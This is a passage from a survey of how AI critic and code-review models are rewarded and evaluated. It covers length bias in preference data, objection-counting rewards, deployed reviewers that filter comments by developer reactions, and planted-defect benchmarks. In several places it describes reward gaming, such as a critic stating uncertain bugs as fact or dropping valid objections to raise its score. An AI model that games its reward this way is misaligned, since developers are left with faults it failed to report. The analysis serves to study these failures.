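The revision-trained critic led the untrained model by 31 points on critiques and 22.5 on revisions. It led the preference-trained critic by only 8.5 points on critiques, but still by 20.5 on revisions. Preference training had made critiques much better liked but hardly more useful. On dialogue tasks, however, the students favoured the preference-trained critic's critiques by 42.5% to 25.0% and the resulting revisions by 42.5% to 35.0%. Any two students agreed about critiques roughly 60% of the time and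 about revisions roughly 77% of the time, so the quality of revisions was also easier to judge.

Yu and colleagues describe the preference-trained critiques as richer and more thorough in their analysis, but vaguer about what to change. One critique suggested citing academic studies, and the model revising the answer made up citations. Another mistakenly criticised a news article instead of its summary.

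So preference training pushed these critics towards writing more, while CriticGPT became more sparing. Differences between the judges could explain this. CriticGPT's raters were people who had to read every critique, knew of a serious bug to look for, and had instructions to mark down nitpicks. The other critics were judged by a Qwen model, for which reading time didn't matter.

Rewarding a critic for better revisions does not guarantee complete criticism, either. The score depends on whether the revision beats the original, not on how many faults it fixes. If a critique of `n_lists` gets the shared list fixed, the revision will probably win every time, and then adding the five nits can't raise the score. The reward encourages the critic to make its main objection clear and easy to act on, but does little to encourage others once that objection is enough to win.

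Developers can also compare a revision with one that a human made. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, reward a reviewer model when another model uses its comment to produce the same edit that the original programmer made. This discourages comments such as "The code is unnecessarily complex", which may be true but doesn't specify what to change. But if the programmer ignored a true objection, the historical edit won't contain the fix, and the comment gets little reward. Their other reward measures how close a comment's meaning is to that of a human reviewer's comment. A critic trained that way would learn to omit what the human reviewer omitted, including any small points the reviewer chose not to mention.

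### Preferences for longer answers

Preference data for AI models more often favor length than brevity. Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on a set of general instructions and found an average absolute correlation of about 0.32 between an answer's length and its reward. They describe this link, and the wordy models that result, as a recurring problem in preference-based training.

A correlation like this doesn't prove that raters are mistaken, since a longer answer may contain more useful content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality with practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Some of the tasks resembled criticism, such as listing the gaps and contradictions in a set of trial documents. Lawyers who compared two outputs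 preferred the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The output of higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have done as well by picking the longer document in most cases.

Yang and colleagues then reversed which output in each pair was longer. They kept the excellent output and regenerated the weaker one, making it longer than the excellent output by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new weaker one had about 2,600. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had already seen in their original form. Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

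To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. Call the effect of length L and the effect of everything else Q, both in percentage points:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. The excellent outputs originally beat an even split by 20.3 points, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The estimate is rough because there were so few lawyers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

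The regenerated rivals were longer than the originals, but the extra words may also have made them better by adding useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues do not call the whole 66% a bias. Other results suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. They preferred the better output about as often when the two differed by fewer than 337 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 961 (65.7%), so they may have noticed which document was longer without caring by how much. They also took a median of under two minutes per comparison, which is fast for two pieces of legal analysis, and the researchers suggest that favouring longer outputs may have saved them time.

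The same lawyers did worse with a detailed scoring guide. They scored the better output higher only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. Replacing an overall preference with a checklist therefore does not guarantee better judgements, although the comparison overstates the advantage of overall preferences if part of their success came from length.

These lawyers, like the raters of padded reviews at NeurIPS, would never have to act on what they read. A reward model trained on their choices would probably also reward a critic for writing more.

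### Side effects of correcting for length

*One Bias After Another* tests whether corrections for length overshoot, using school maths problems that each have a wrong answer and a correct answer of ordinary length, plus a correct answer padded to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older reward model did no better than chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded. Several newer models, already corrected for length, made more mistakes when the correct answer was padded.

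The paper's own correction finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones, then subtracts it before the model computes a score. This narrowed the gap in both the older and newer models without reducing their accuracy on answers of ordinary length.

Lamparth and colleagues applied another published correction to the five reward models mentioned above, and the average correlation between length and reward across all answers dropped from about 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. In training, a critic's critiques are compared with others of the same code or paper, so a reward model with this fault would teach the critic to be brief despite the low overall correlation.

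When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length directly, the average answer shrank only from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to select answers, and then measuring traits that the correction wasn't meant to affect. For a critic model, those traits should include recall.

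Tentative objections are especially at risk of being scored too low. Reward models in *One Bias After Another* were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, because they tended to prefer a confident wrong answer. A critic that suspects a bug but isn't sure could get a higher reward by stating it as fact, or by leaving it out, than by honestly writing "this may be a problem".

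### Rewards that count objections

Some researchers reward critics for the individual objections they raise instead of using overall preferences. If the reward counts only coverage, a model can score well by listing everything it can think of. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which deals with AI answers in general, adds a precision term to prevent this. A grader model checks whether each part of an answer is factually correct and necessary. For a critique, the precision score would therefore depend on which points the grader judged necessary.

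For reviews of scientific papers, *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines an objection as sound if its premises are correct, and as substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that one of the reviewed paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. The researchers collected about 23,000 objections to 989 machine-learning papers, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.4 label each one.

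| Label | Share of objections |
|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 27.1% |
| Sound but not substantive | 27.9% |
| Not sound | 45.0% |

More than half of the sound objections were therefore too minor or too unrelated to the main claims to count. The critic's reward is its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and only objections that are both sound and substantive count towards either. A true but minor objection lowers precision as much as a false alarm.

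If the shared list is the only substantive fault in `n_lists`, this reward gives the short critique a score of 1. The long critique scores about 0.29 because its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/6. CRScore's relevance measure has the same mathematical form, but it gave the short critique 0.29 and the long one 1, only because it counted the five nits as worth mentioning.

The reward is less hostile to doubtful objections than to nits. Suppose that a critic has raised m objections, that T of them are good, and that the reference list contains n good objections in all. If each good objection matches exactly one entry on the list, then:

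F1 = 2T / (m + n)

Adding an objection that has probability p of being a new match changes the expected score to 2(T + p) / (m + 1 + n). This is an improvement when p exceeds T / (m + n), which is half the current F1. A critic with an F1 of 0.5 therefore gains by raising any objection with more than a 25% chance of being sound, substantive and on the list, but gains nothing by pointing out a misspelling, even if it is certain of the error.

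Ryu and colleagues used this reward to train a small model. On papers it hadn't seen, the model outperformed frontier models, as well as models of its own size trained on overall preferences or on similarity to human reviews. The test defined a good objection the same way the reward did, which favours this model. But training on papers also improved its reviews of code and legal contracts and its feedback on stories, so it had learned something more general.

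This critic is explicitly meant to leave out minor objections, and its users can know that from its definition. But which objections count as minor is still a matter of opinion. Experts who labelled a sample of the objections agreed less about severity (a correlation of 0.56) than about soundness (0.64), as did the scientists who judged reviews of *Nature* papers. An objection that one expert calls moderate and another calls minor will sometimes be wrongly treated as minor, and the critic will learn to leave out others like it.

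Developers can shift a critic's balance between precision and recall by changing its rewards. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a critic that judges whether solutions to maths problems are correct. Changing its rewards for recognising correct and incorrect solutions made it more or less likely to call a doubtful solution wrong, and its precision and recall moved in opposite directions. However, this critic only had to give a verdict, not choose which of several true objections to mention.

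Researchers would have to measure recall separately at each level of severity to see whether training makes critics drop minor objections, serious ones or both. PaperCritic's recall covers only substantive objections, so omitting a minor one never counts as a miss. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which trains a critic to help a model write code, breaks down its results by type of bug. Errors fell in all seven categories, with the largest drop, 34%, in mistakes about importing and calling other software, but mistakes of that type can be trivial or disastrous.

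*CR-Bench* (2026) reports recall by severity for four code review agents, all of which found high-severity defects much more often than medium- or low-severity ones. Training may have taught the agents to leave out minor defects, or severe defects may be easier to find. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it compares different agents rather than one critic before and after preference training.

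## Deployed code reviewers that learn from user reactions

Companies that sell AI code reviewers can track how developers respond to each comment. A developer may click thumbs up or thumbs down, reply, edit the code or do nothing, and the companies use these responses to decide which comments their reviewers should make in future. These developers are mostly the people the comments are addressed to, and they spend their own time on every comment. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which have products to sell and choose which figures to publish.

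Developers rarely click the feedback buttons. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), developers at Google gave explicit feedback on about 10% of an automatic reviewer's comments during code review and 2% of its comments in their editing software, but they resolved an estimated 40%. Companies therefore rely heavily on code edits, the signal that Bosu and colleagues studied at Microsoft.

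### Greptile's filter for unwanted comments

When Greptile launched its AI reviewer, users' main complaint was that it commented too much. It could leave ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and authors began to ignore all of them. Daksh, a co-founder, described the company's attempts to fix this in a December 2024 talk. Greptile had judged about 19% of its existing comments good, 2% wrong and 79% nits, by which Daksh means true comments that the developer didn't care about.

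That definition depends on the developer's interest rather than on how serious the fault is, so it could include a serious objection that the developer found too much work to act on. The address rate was also 19% at the time, which suggests that Greptile counted a comment as good if the developer acted on it.

Greptile first tried changing the model's instructions, but no wording reduced the nits without also reducing the critical comments. Adding examples of good and bad comments made the reviewer worse, because the model picked up superficial features of the examples. Greptile then had a model rate the severity of each comment from 1 to 10 and dropped those below 7, but the ratings were nearly random.

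The method that worked used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Greptile stored embeddings of each team's past comments along with the team's responses. Its filter blocked a new comment if it closely resembled at least three that developers had downvoted, unless it also resembled three that they had upvoted. Within two weeks, the address rate among existing users rose from 19% to over 55%.

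Deleting comments can produce that increase without improving a single one:

| What the filter removes from 100 comments, 19 of them addressed | Comments left | Addressed comments left | Address rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 66 ignored comments | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| 73 ignored comments and 9 addressed ones | 18 | 10 | 56% |

If the filter removes only ignored comments, authors save time and lose nothing they would have used. If it also removes nine comments they would have acted on, they lose almost half the benefit, but the address rate is the same. Daksh gives the rate but not the number of addressed comments, so either case is possible.

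Comments with similar wording can differ greatly in importance. A team building a prototype might downvote three comments about missing error handling. Once customers depend on the program, those downvotes could lead the filter to suppress a similar comment that the model has already written and that would have prevented a crash. Developers never see the suppressed comment, so they can't upvote it to correct the filter.

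Greptile now advertises a reviewer that learns each team's tolerance for minor suggestions, such as whether the team fixes style issues or ignores them. This is sensible, because teams do differ. But Greptile also tells customers that "High addressed rates mean Greptile is learning what matters". High rates could equally mean that it has learned to leave out whatever the team tends to ignore.

### Atlassian's comment ranker

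The software company Atlassian trained a model to predict which code review comments would lead to an edit. The model was built from ModernBERT, a small open language model, using the text of about 53,000 comments that Atlassian's AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, had made on the company's own code. Each comment's label recorded whether the code's author later changed the line it was attached to. This "comment ranker" scores each new comment from 0 to 1, and Rovo Dev posts only those that score above a threshold.

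The ranker receives the comment but not the code. It can learn that authors usually act on comments about a certain kind of error, but it can't check whether the error is present or how much damage it would do.

An earlier version, trained on about 10,000 comments, had a resolution rate of about 40% in a limited set of projects. The rate fell to about 33% when Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its projects, then recovered to about 40% after retraining on the larger set. Atlassian puts the overall rate at 40% to 45%, compared with about 45% for human comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.70% for the AI reviewer and 44.45% for people, based on one week in July 2025.

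Before it used the ranker, Atlassian filtered comments with simpler rules, such as allowing only certain categories. It says these rules improved precision "albeit giving up recall". It doesn't report how the ranker affected recall, but it says coverage stayed similar. This probably means that the reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, though not necessarily on as many faults.

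Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that pull requests with AI comments took a median of 14.35 hours from creation to completion, compared with 20.73 hours for those without. Pull requests with AI comments also had fewer human comments, 2.87 on average instead of 4.45. The researchers count this as reduced work for reviewers, but in a separate test on past changes, only 7% of pull requests had any AI comment that matched a human one in location and meaning. If the AI reviewer seldom makes the objections that people make, it can't have replaced many of them one for one, and people may not have raised some objections that they otherwise would have.

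Pull requests with and without AI comments may have differed in other ways, although human comments also became less frequent across the company after the rollout. Faster reviews also aren't necessarily better. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in which AI agents' involvement was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

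### Easy fixes and design objections

If programmers act mostly on objections that are quick to address, a reviewer that learns from their edits could come to neglect important objections that take longer. In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,000 of Rovo Dev's comments by type and checked whether the programmer later changed the exact line commented on.

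| Type of comment | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Readability, such as naming and formatting | 43.3% (586 of 1,354) |
| Bugs | 41.9% (399 of 952) |
| Maintainability, such as documentation, tests and security | 36.2% (483 of 1,333) |
| Design, such as structure and complexity | 28.6% |

The difference between user reactions to readability comments and to bug comments is small enough to be due to chance. A ranker trained on these reactions would therefore learn little preference for a comment about a crash over one about a variable's name, but it would tend to rank comments about design lower.

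A threshold can exaggerate the difference between comment types. A ranker that used only a comment's type and required at least a 35% chance of an edit would post every readability comment and no design comments, even though authors would have acted on more than a quarter of the design comments. Atlassian's ranker uses the whole text, so it can pick out some promising design comments, but the threshold still favors comments on readability.

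The low rate for design may partly be a measurement error, because authors often have to fix a design problem somewhere other than the commented line. The categories are also rough, because GPT-4.1 assigned them and agreed only moderately with human labels (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Developers value some objections of this kind. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that in Turzo and Bosu's survey, suggestions for a different solution were among the five most useful types of comment, while code organisation ranked lower. This suggests that edits are a poor guide to the value of at least some design comments. The survey doesn't show that design comments as a whole are more useful, because Atlassian's design category combines these suggestions with comments on code organisation.

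Atlassian presents the pattern as a reason to divide the work. Rovo Dev concentrates on the types of issue developers most often act on, which leaves people free to think about larger improvements. This could work well if human reviewers raise the design objections, but human comments at Atlassian have dropped, so it is worth checking whether they do.

### Issues that Bugbot missed

Bugbot is a code reviewer from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. An early version searched each change several times, with the parts of the change in a different order each time, and kept only the issues that turned up in several searches. *Building a better Bugbot* calls this surprisingly effective. The filter removes many false alarms, but also real issues that are hard to find. Suppose an issue has to appear in at least three of five independent searches. An obvious misspelling that each search has a 90%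 chance of finding will survive 99% of the time. A subtle security hole with a 30% chance per search will turn up at least once 83% of the time, but will survive only 16% of the time.

Zhao reports in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the resolution rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78% in 2026. Bugbot also found more bugs over that period, so deleting comments can't fully explain the rise. But Cursor made the rate its target, testing each proposed change to Bugbot and shipping those that raised it. Zhao also treats the unresolved 48% of Bugbot's early findings as false positives, which ignores the possibility that some were correct but the code's author chose not to act on them.

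In April 2026 Cursor added rules that Bugbot, its code reviewer, learns from each project's reviews. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, Bugbot learns from reactions to its comments, replies to them, and human reviewers' comments about issues it missed. It turns this feedback into candidate rules, activates those that gather support and disables those that stop being useful.

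Human reviewers' comments on issues that Bugbot missed matter most for recall, because they give the system a reason to raise more objections of that kind. When users downvote or ignore a Bugbot comment, the system gets feedback only on an objection it has already made, and that feedback usually discourages similar ones.

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) describe Kleene, a similar system at the Japanese company GA technologies that learns from past discussions between developers. To find out which human comments add something new, they hide the comment, give a model the same code change and let it try up to three times to make the same point. The model never did in 627 of 974 tests (64%). Most of these discussions had already passed a screening for general value, so they weren't a random sample of human comments.

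Kleene then turns the missed points into rules. Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them in a draft comment, and 94 led to a comment followed by a recorded code change. An unused rule may concern a rare situation, so a low count isn't a good reason to delete it. Citation counts can also overstate a rule's usefulness. Of 79 later comments citing 12 rules that were examined more closely, 45 didn't ask for any change.

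Learning from human comments can't reveal a fault that the human reviewer also missed, or one that the reviewer noticed but didn't mention. Many developers in Newman and colleagues' survey leave smaller issues unmentioned. If reviewers start to trust Bugbot and look less carefully, they will also write fewer of the comments that could correct it.

Reviewers and authors may also disagree about a rule. A reviewer who wants clearer names can prompt Bugbot to learn a rule about naming, and authors who find the resulting comments tedious can downvote them until Bugbot disables it. Similarly, BitsAI-CR uses its Outdated Rate to help decide when to retire rules that are precise but ignored, as Asada and colleagues note.

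Kleene withheld 5,590 of the 13,287 comments it drafted during the study. It posts a comment only if it judges that the issue could cause a fault in use or a problem later, that the issue affects other people who write similar code, and that the comment's reasons would persuade the developer. It could therefore withhold a true and important objection if the developer would be hard to convince.

### Precision by choice at OpenAI

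OpenAI decided in advance that its Codex reviewer should favour precision, because developers bypass noisy tools. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by having experienced software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. An ordinary GPT-5 model that saw only the changed code found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for code review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. This comparison doesn't show how many correct but minor objections GPT-5-Codex left out, or how many high-impact ones.

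The engineers were outside raters, and Trębacz said in a talk that they found it very hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Recipients can struggle too: Trębacz was sure that one of the reviewer's comments on her own code was wrong, but after an hour of investigation she found that it was right. If she had clicked thumbs down after the first minute, she would have recorded a correct comment as a false alarm.

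More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments overall, and after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues don't report what share of comments received a reaction, so the 80% may describe a small and unusually engaged group. They also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which would be better evidence of the reviewer's value than reactions or edits, but they give no figure.

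Trębacz said that users' responses could also provide extra signals for training, but warned that this might favour what is easy to measure over the worst cases. In an account of how the monitoring company Datadog uses Codex, OpenAI quotes a team leader, Brad Carter, who cares more about preventing incidents than saving time. Resolution rates don't reflect that priority, because each resolved comment out of 1,000 adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate, whether it prevents a major outage or corrects a typo.

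The automatic checks that OpenAI uses while training models to write code favour recall instead, since no developer has to read their output. They can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code should do. The deployed reviewer often must guess what the developer intended, which makes an overconfident objection more likely to be wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes. A model trained too hard to satisfy a reviewer might learn habits that frustrate users, such as writing in an overly cautious or stylised way. The model might also repeat any faults that the reviewer had learned to ignore because developers were impatient.

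### Developers' responses in independent studies

A product's resolution rate depends heavily on who measures it and how. Zhao compared several products on public projects in 2026, using a language model to judge whether the author had addressed each comment before the change was accepted. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI comments on 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if a developer had marked the discussion as resolved.

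| AI reviewer | Addressed, according to Zhao | Marked as resolved, according to Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Cursor comes first by a wide margin in its own published comparison, while Copilot comes first in the independent study. The two comparisons covered different projects and defined success differently, which matters because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which product gives the best criticism.

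Comments that included a ready-made edit, which the author could apply directly on GitHub, had a success rate of 75.5%, compared with 64.6% for the others. (These figures also count comments that developers said they had addressed but didn't mark as resolved.) The difference partly reflects better comments, since a ready-made edit saves the author effort. But a system that learns from which comments are resolved could also become more likely to flag faults it can fix in a few lines. The 653 comments that offered no explanation had the highest rate, 83.7%, and 89% of them concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and naming, where a fault like a misspelling needs little explanation.

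Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to a comment but nobody had marked it as resolved. The developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them and defended a deliberate design decision in 112. The comment was incorrect in only 67. Other developers put off the fix, delegated it or accepted a known drawback. These figures make it hard to treat all unresolved comments as false alarms, as Zhao does, but they cover only comments that received a reply, as 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the data did.

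False alarms were more common in a study of CodeRabbit, another popular AI reviewer. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 of its comments and analysed the 31,073 that received replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The table shows the reasons for rejection, which a language model classified from the developers' replies.

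| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% |
| Deliberate trade-off by the developer | 23.7% |
| Developer's personal preference | 18.3% |
| Outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Already dealt with | 4.7% |

Lin and colleagues count comments as valid if developers rejected them because of trade-offs or preferences. In one example, CodeRabbit asked for error handling and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype. By this count, about 24% of the comments with replies were false alarms and another 24% were valid but unwanted. Greptile's figures were 2% and 79%. The gap may reflect different products and dates, but developers may also reply more often to false alarms than to nits, which would overrepresent false alarms among comments with replies. The developers could also be wrong, as Trębacz almost was.

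The share of comments that developers accepted grew by about half a percentage point per month between September 2023 and September 2025. Among rejected comments, the share that was valid but unwanted grew too. If that trend continues, reviewers that learn from rejections will increasingly learn to leave out valid objections.

Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, and the best reached an F1 score of 76%. They suggest using such a model to block comments before developers see them. Since 42% of the rejected comments were valid, the filter would block many valid comments along with the invalid ones. It could be more selective if its training data recorded why each developer rejected a comment.

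### Edits that leave the fault in place

A programmer can resolve a comment without fixing the fault it describes. Suppose a reviewer warns the author of `n_lists` about the shared list, and the author replaces `[[]] * n` with `[list()] * n`. The new line looks like an attempt at a fix, but Python still makes one list and repeats it n times. A system that checks whether the line changed would count the comment as a success.

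A programmer can also repair only part of a fault, or repair it completely and bring it back in a later edit. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested how a line-based measure handles these cases. The study constructed 441 edit histories of small Python programs with known faults, covering good repairs, partial repairs, cosmetic edits and relapses. A set of tests checked after each edit whether the fault remained.

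The line-based measure marked a comment as resolved once the original line had changed, and never reversed that status. It counted the fault as fixed in 460 (73%) of the 631 cases where the fault was still present. In another 41 cases, it counted the fault as unfixed when the developer had fixed it by adding code around the original line. The 73% depends on how many cosmetic edits and relapses the study included, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real projects, where developers who read a comment and edit the line will usually be trying to fix the fault.

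Alenezi's alternative attaches a few tests to each objection and reruns them whenever a relevant part of the code changes. With three tests per objection, it wrongly counted the fault as fixed in 11% of cases where it remained. With only a test of the reviewer's own example, it did so in 37%, because every partial repair passed. Test results would be a more reliable signal for training a reviewer than changes to a line, but they suit some objections better than others. A test can show whether `n_lists` returns separate lists, but not whether its name is descriptive enough.

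## Tests against planted and known defects

Developers can react only to comments a reviewer posted, so their edits and clicks show little about what the reviewer left out. To count omissions, researchers need a list of the faults in a piece of work, made without the reviewer's help. They can plant the faults themselves, trace faults that came to light later, or collect objections other people raised. If the list contains eight faults and a review mentions two, the review has six omissions and a recall of 25%.

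### Deliberate errors in medical papers

Reviewers for a medical journal did about that well in the 1990s. With the authors' permission, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 potential reviewers from the journal's database, 221 of whom returned a report (abstract in Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*, 1997). These reviewers commented on a median of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five.

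Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers would find more defects if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without being told it was part of a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. The low counts are therefore unlikely to be due to reviewers taking less care because they knew the review was an exercise.

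A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer was to receive the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training had only small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

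Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of the rest. A reviewer who mentioned only this error would score 1/9. That review could still be defensible, because the error may be reason enough to reject the paper, and listing the other eight would take time without changing anything for the editor. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors overall. Many of them had probably overlooked the errors or thought them unimportant.

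Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but reviewers tend to find the same errors, so the extra reviewers help less than one might expect. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, together they would find 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of them. Suppose instead that three of the nine errors are fairly obvious, with a 60% chance per reviewer, and the other six have a 15% chance. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would find only about 57% of the errors, and most of the errors they missed would be among the six harder ones.

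### Bugs that human reviewers let through

McAleese and colleagues also planted faults, to train and test CriticGPT, but planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make by accident. Pereira and colleagues instead use real bugs from SWE-Bench, a collection of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, along with the code that fixed them. They turn each problem into a review task as follows:

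1. A language model judges whether a reviewer could have spotted the bug from the code alone. If not, they discard it.
2. The project's version history shows which earlier pull request introduced the lines that the fix later changed.
3. If those lines came from exactly one pull request, they keep the task. The AI reviewer then has to review that pull request as if it were new.

This leaves 584 of SWE-Bench's 2,294 problems. The published scores cover 174 of them, which come from a subset that people had checked for an earlier benchmark. Pereira and colleagues use "known-defect detection rate" for the share of these bugs that a reviewer identifies. This is recall against an answer key with one entry per pull request.

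The best systems found about a third of the bugs. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and both criticised and revised their own reviews before submitting them. OpenAI has since released newer models. A third is a better result than it sounds, because the test included only bugs that were missed in whatever human review the pull request received. Human reviewers would therefore have scored close to zero, so comparing this result with the *BMJ* reviewers' 30% is meaningless.

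*CR-Bench*, which Pereira and colleagues published earlier in 2026, reported that pressing an agent to find what it had missed produced more bugs but also more noise. In the newer study, self-criticism raised both the detection rate and the usefulness rate for all four models tested. Both studies included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, so the disagreement may come from differences in the prompts or the scoring. It is at least possible, then, for a reviewer to omit less without wasting more of the reader's time.

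The newer results also qualify what the first version found about severity. GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium ones, and GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference. If severe bugs were simply easier to see, the smaller models should also catch a larger share of them. The GPT-5 models may be better at the reasoning that severe bugs require, or they may selectively report the bugs that matter most.

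The usefulness rate depends heavily on the judge. Three language models scored the same comments, and GPT-5.4 gave all nine systems a higher usefulness rate than the other two judges. Human judges aren't a firm standard either, since pairwise agreement among three expert developers who labelled 60 comments ranged from 48% to 75%. It is therefore safer to compare reviewers scored by the same judge than to rely on any single percentage.

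### Thirty comments or one

An answer key with several objections per pull request makes it easier to compare short and long critiques. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on 200 pull requests with a key of 1,505 comments, about 7.5 each on average. More than 80 senior engineers checked the key, which was compiled with help from AI. A reviewer's comment counts as correct only if a language model judges that it raises the same concern as a comment in the key, at the same place in the code.

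The table compares Li and colleagues' own reviewer, OpenCodeReview, with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each can run on different models.

| Reviewer | Model | Comments per pull request | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
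| OpenCodeReview | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.3 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview | GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% |

With Opus 4.6, Claude Code covered 134 more entries in the key than OpenCodeReview but wrote 5,091 more comments. A developer would have to read about 38 extra comments for each extra match. Few would, and those who gave up might miss even the matches that the shorter review also contained. Codex wrote barely one comment per pull request, yet it had lower precision than OpenCodeReview, which wrote almost three times as many comments with the same model.

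The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 is more relevant to suppression. In Claude Code, the newer model wrote 80% fewer comments and matched 56% fewer entries in the key. In OpenCodeReview, it wrote 48% fewer comments and matched 42% fewer entries, so listed objections fell almost as much as unlisted ones. We would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to say less, but the newer model would produce the same numbers if it stopped its search earlier, for example. Li and colleagues did not study how Anthropic trained either model.

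Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these models, so the table is a poor guide to which reviewer is best today. Li and colleagues also designed the top-ranked reviewer. They rank reviewers by F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. A team that cared mostly about catching faults, and had software to sort the comments, might reasonably prefer Claude Code for its 28.9% recall.

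### A cautious checker

A checker with high precision can still miss a very large number of defects. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns pull requests into test tasks for coding models. Language models check the quality of these tasks, for instance whether the tests match the written description of the problem. Although this is quality control for a benchmark rather than code review, it also requires deciding which doubts are worth raising. The researchers compared three models with two experienced human checkers.

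| Checker | Precision | Recall | Share of sound tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.952 | 0.370 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.423 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.615 |
| Senior human checker | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.308 |
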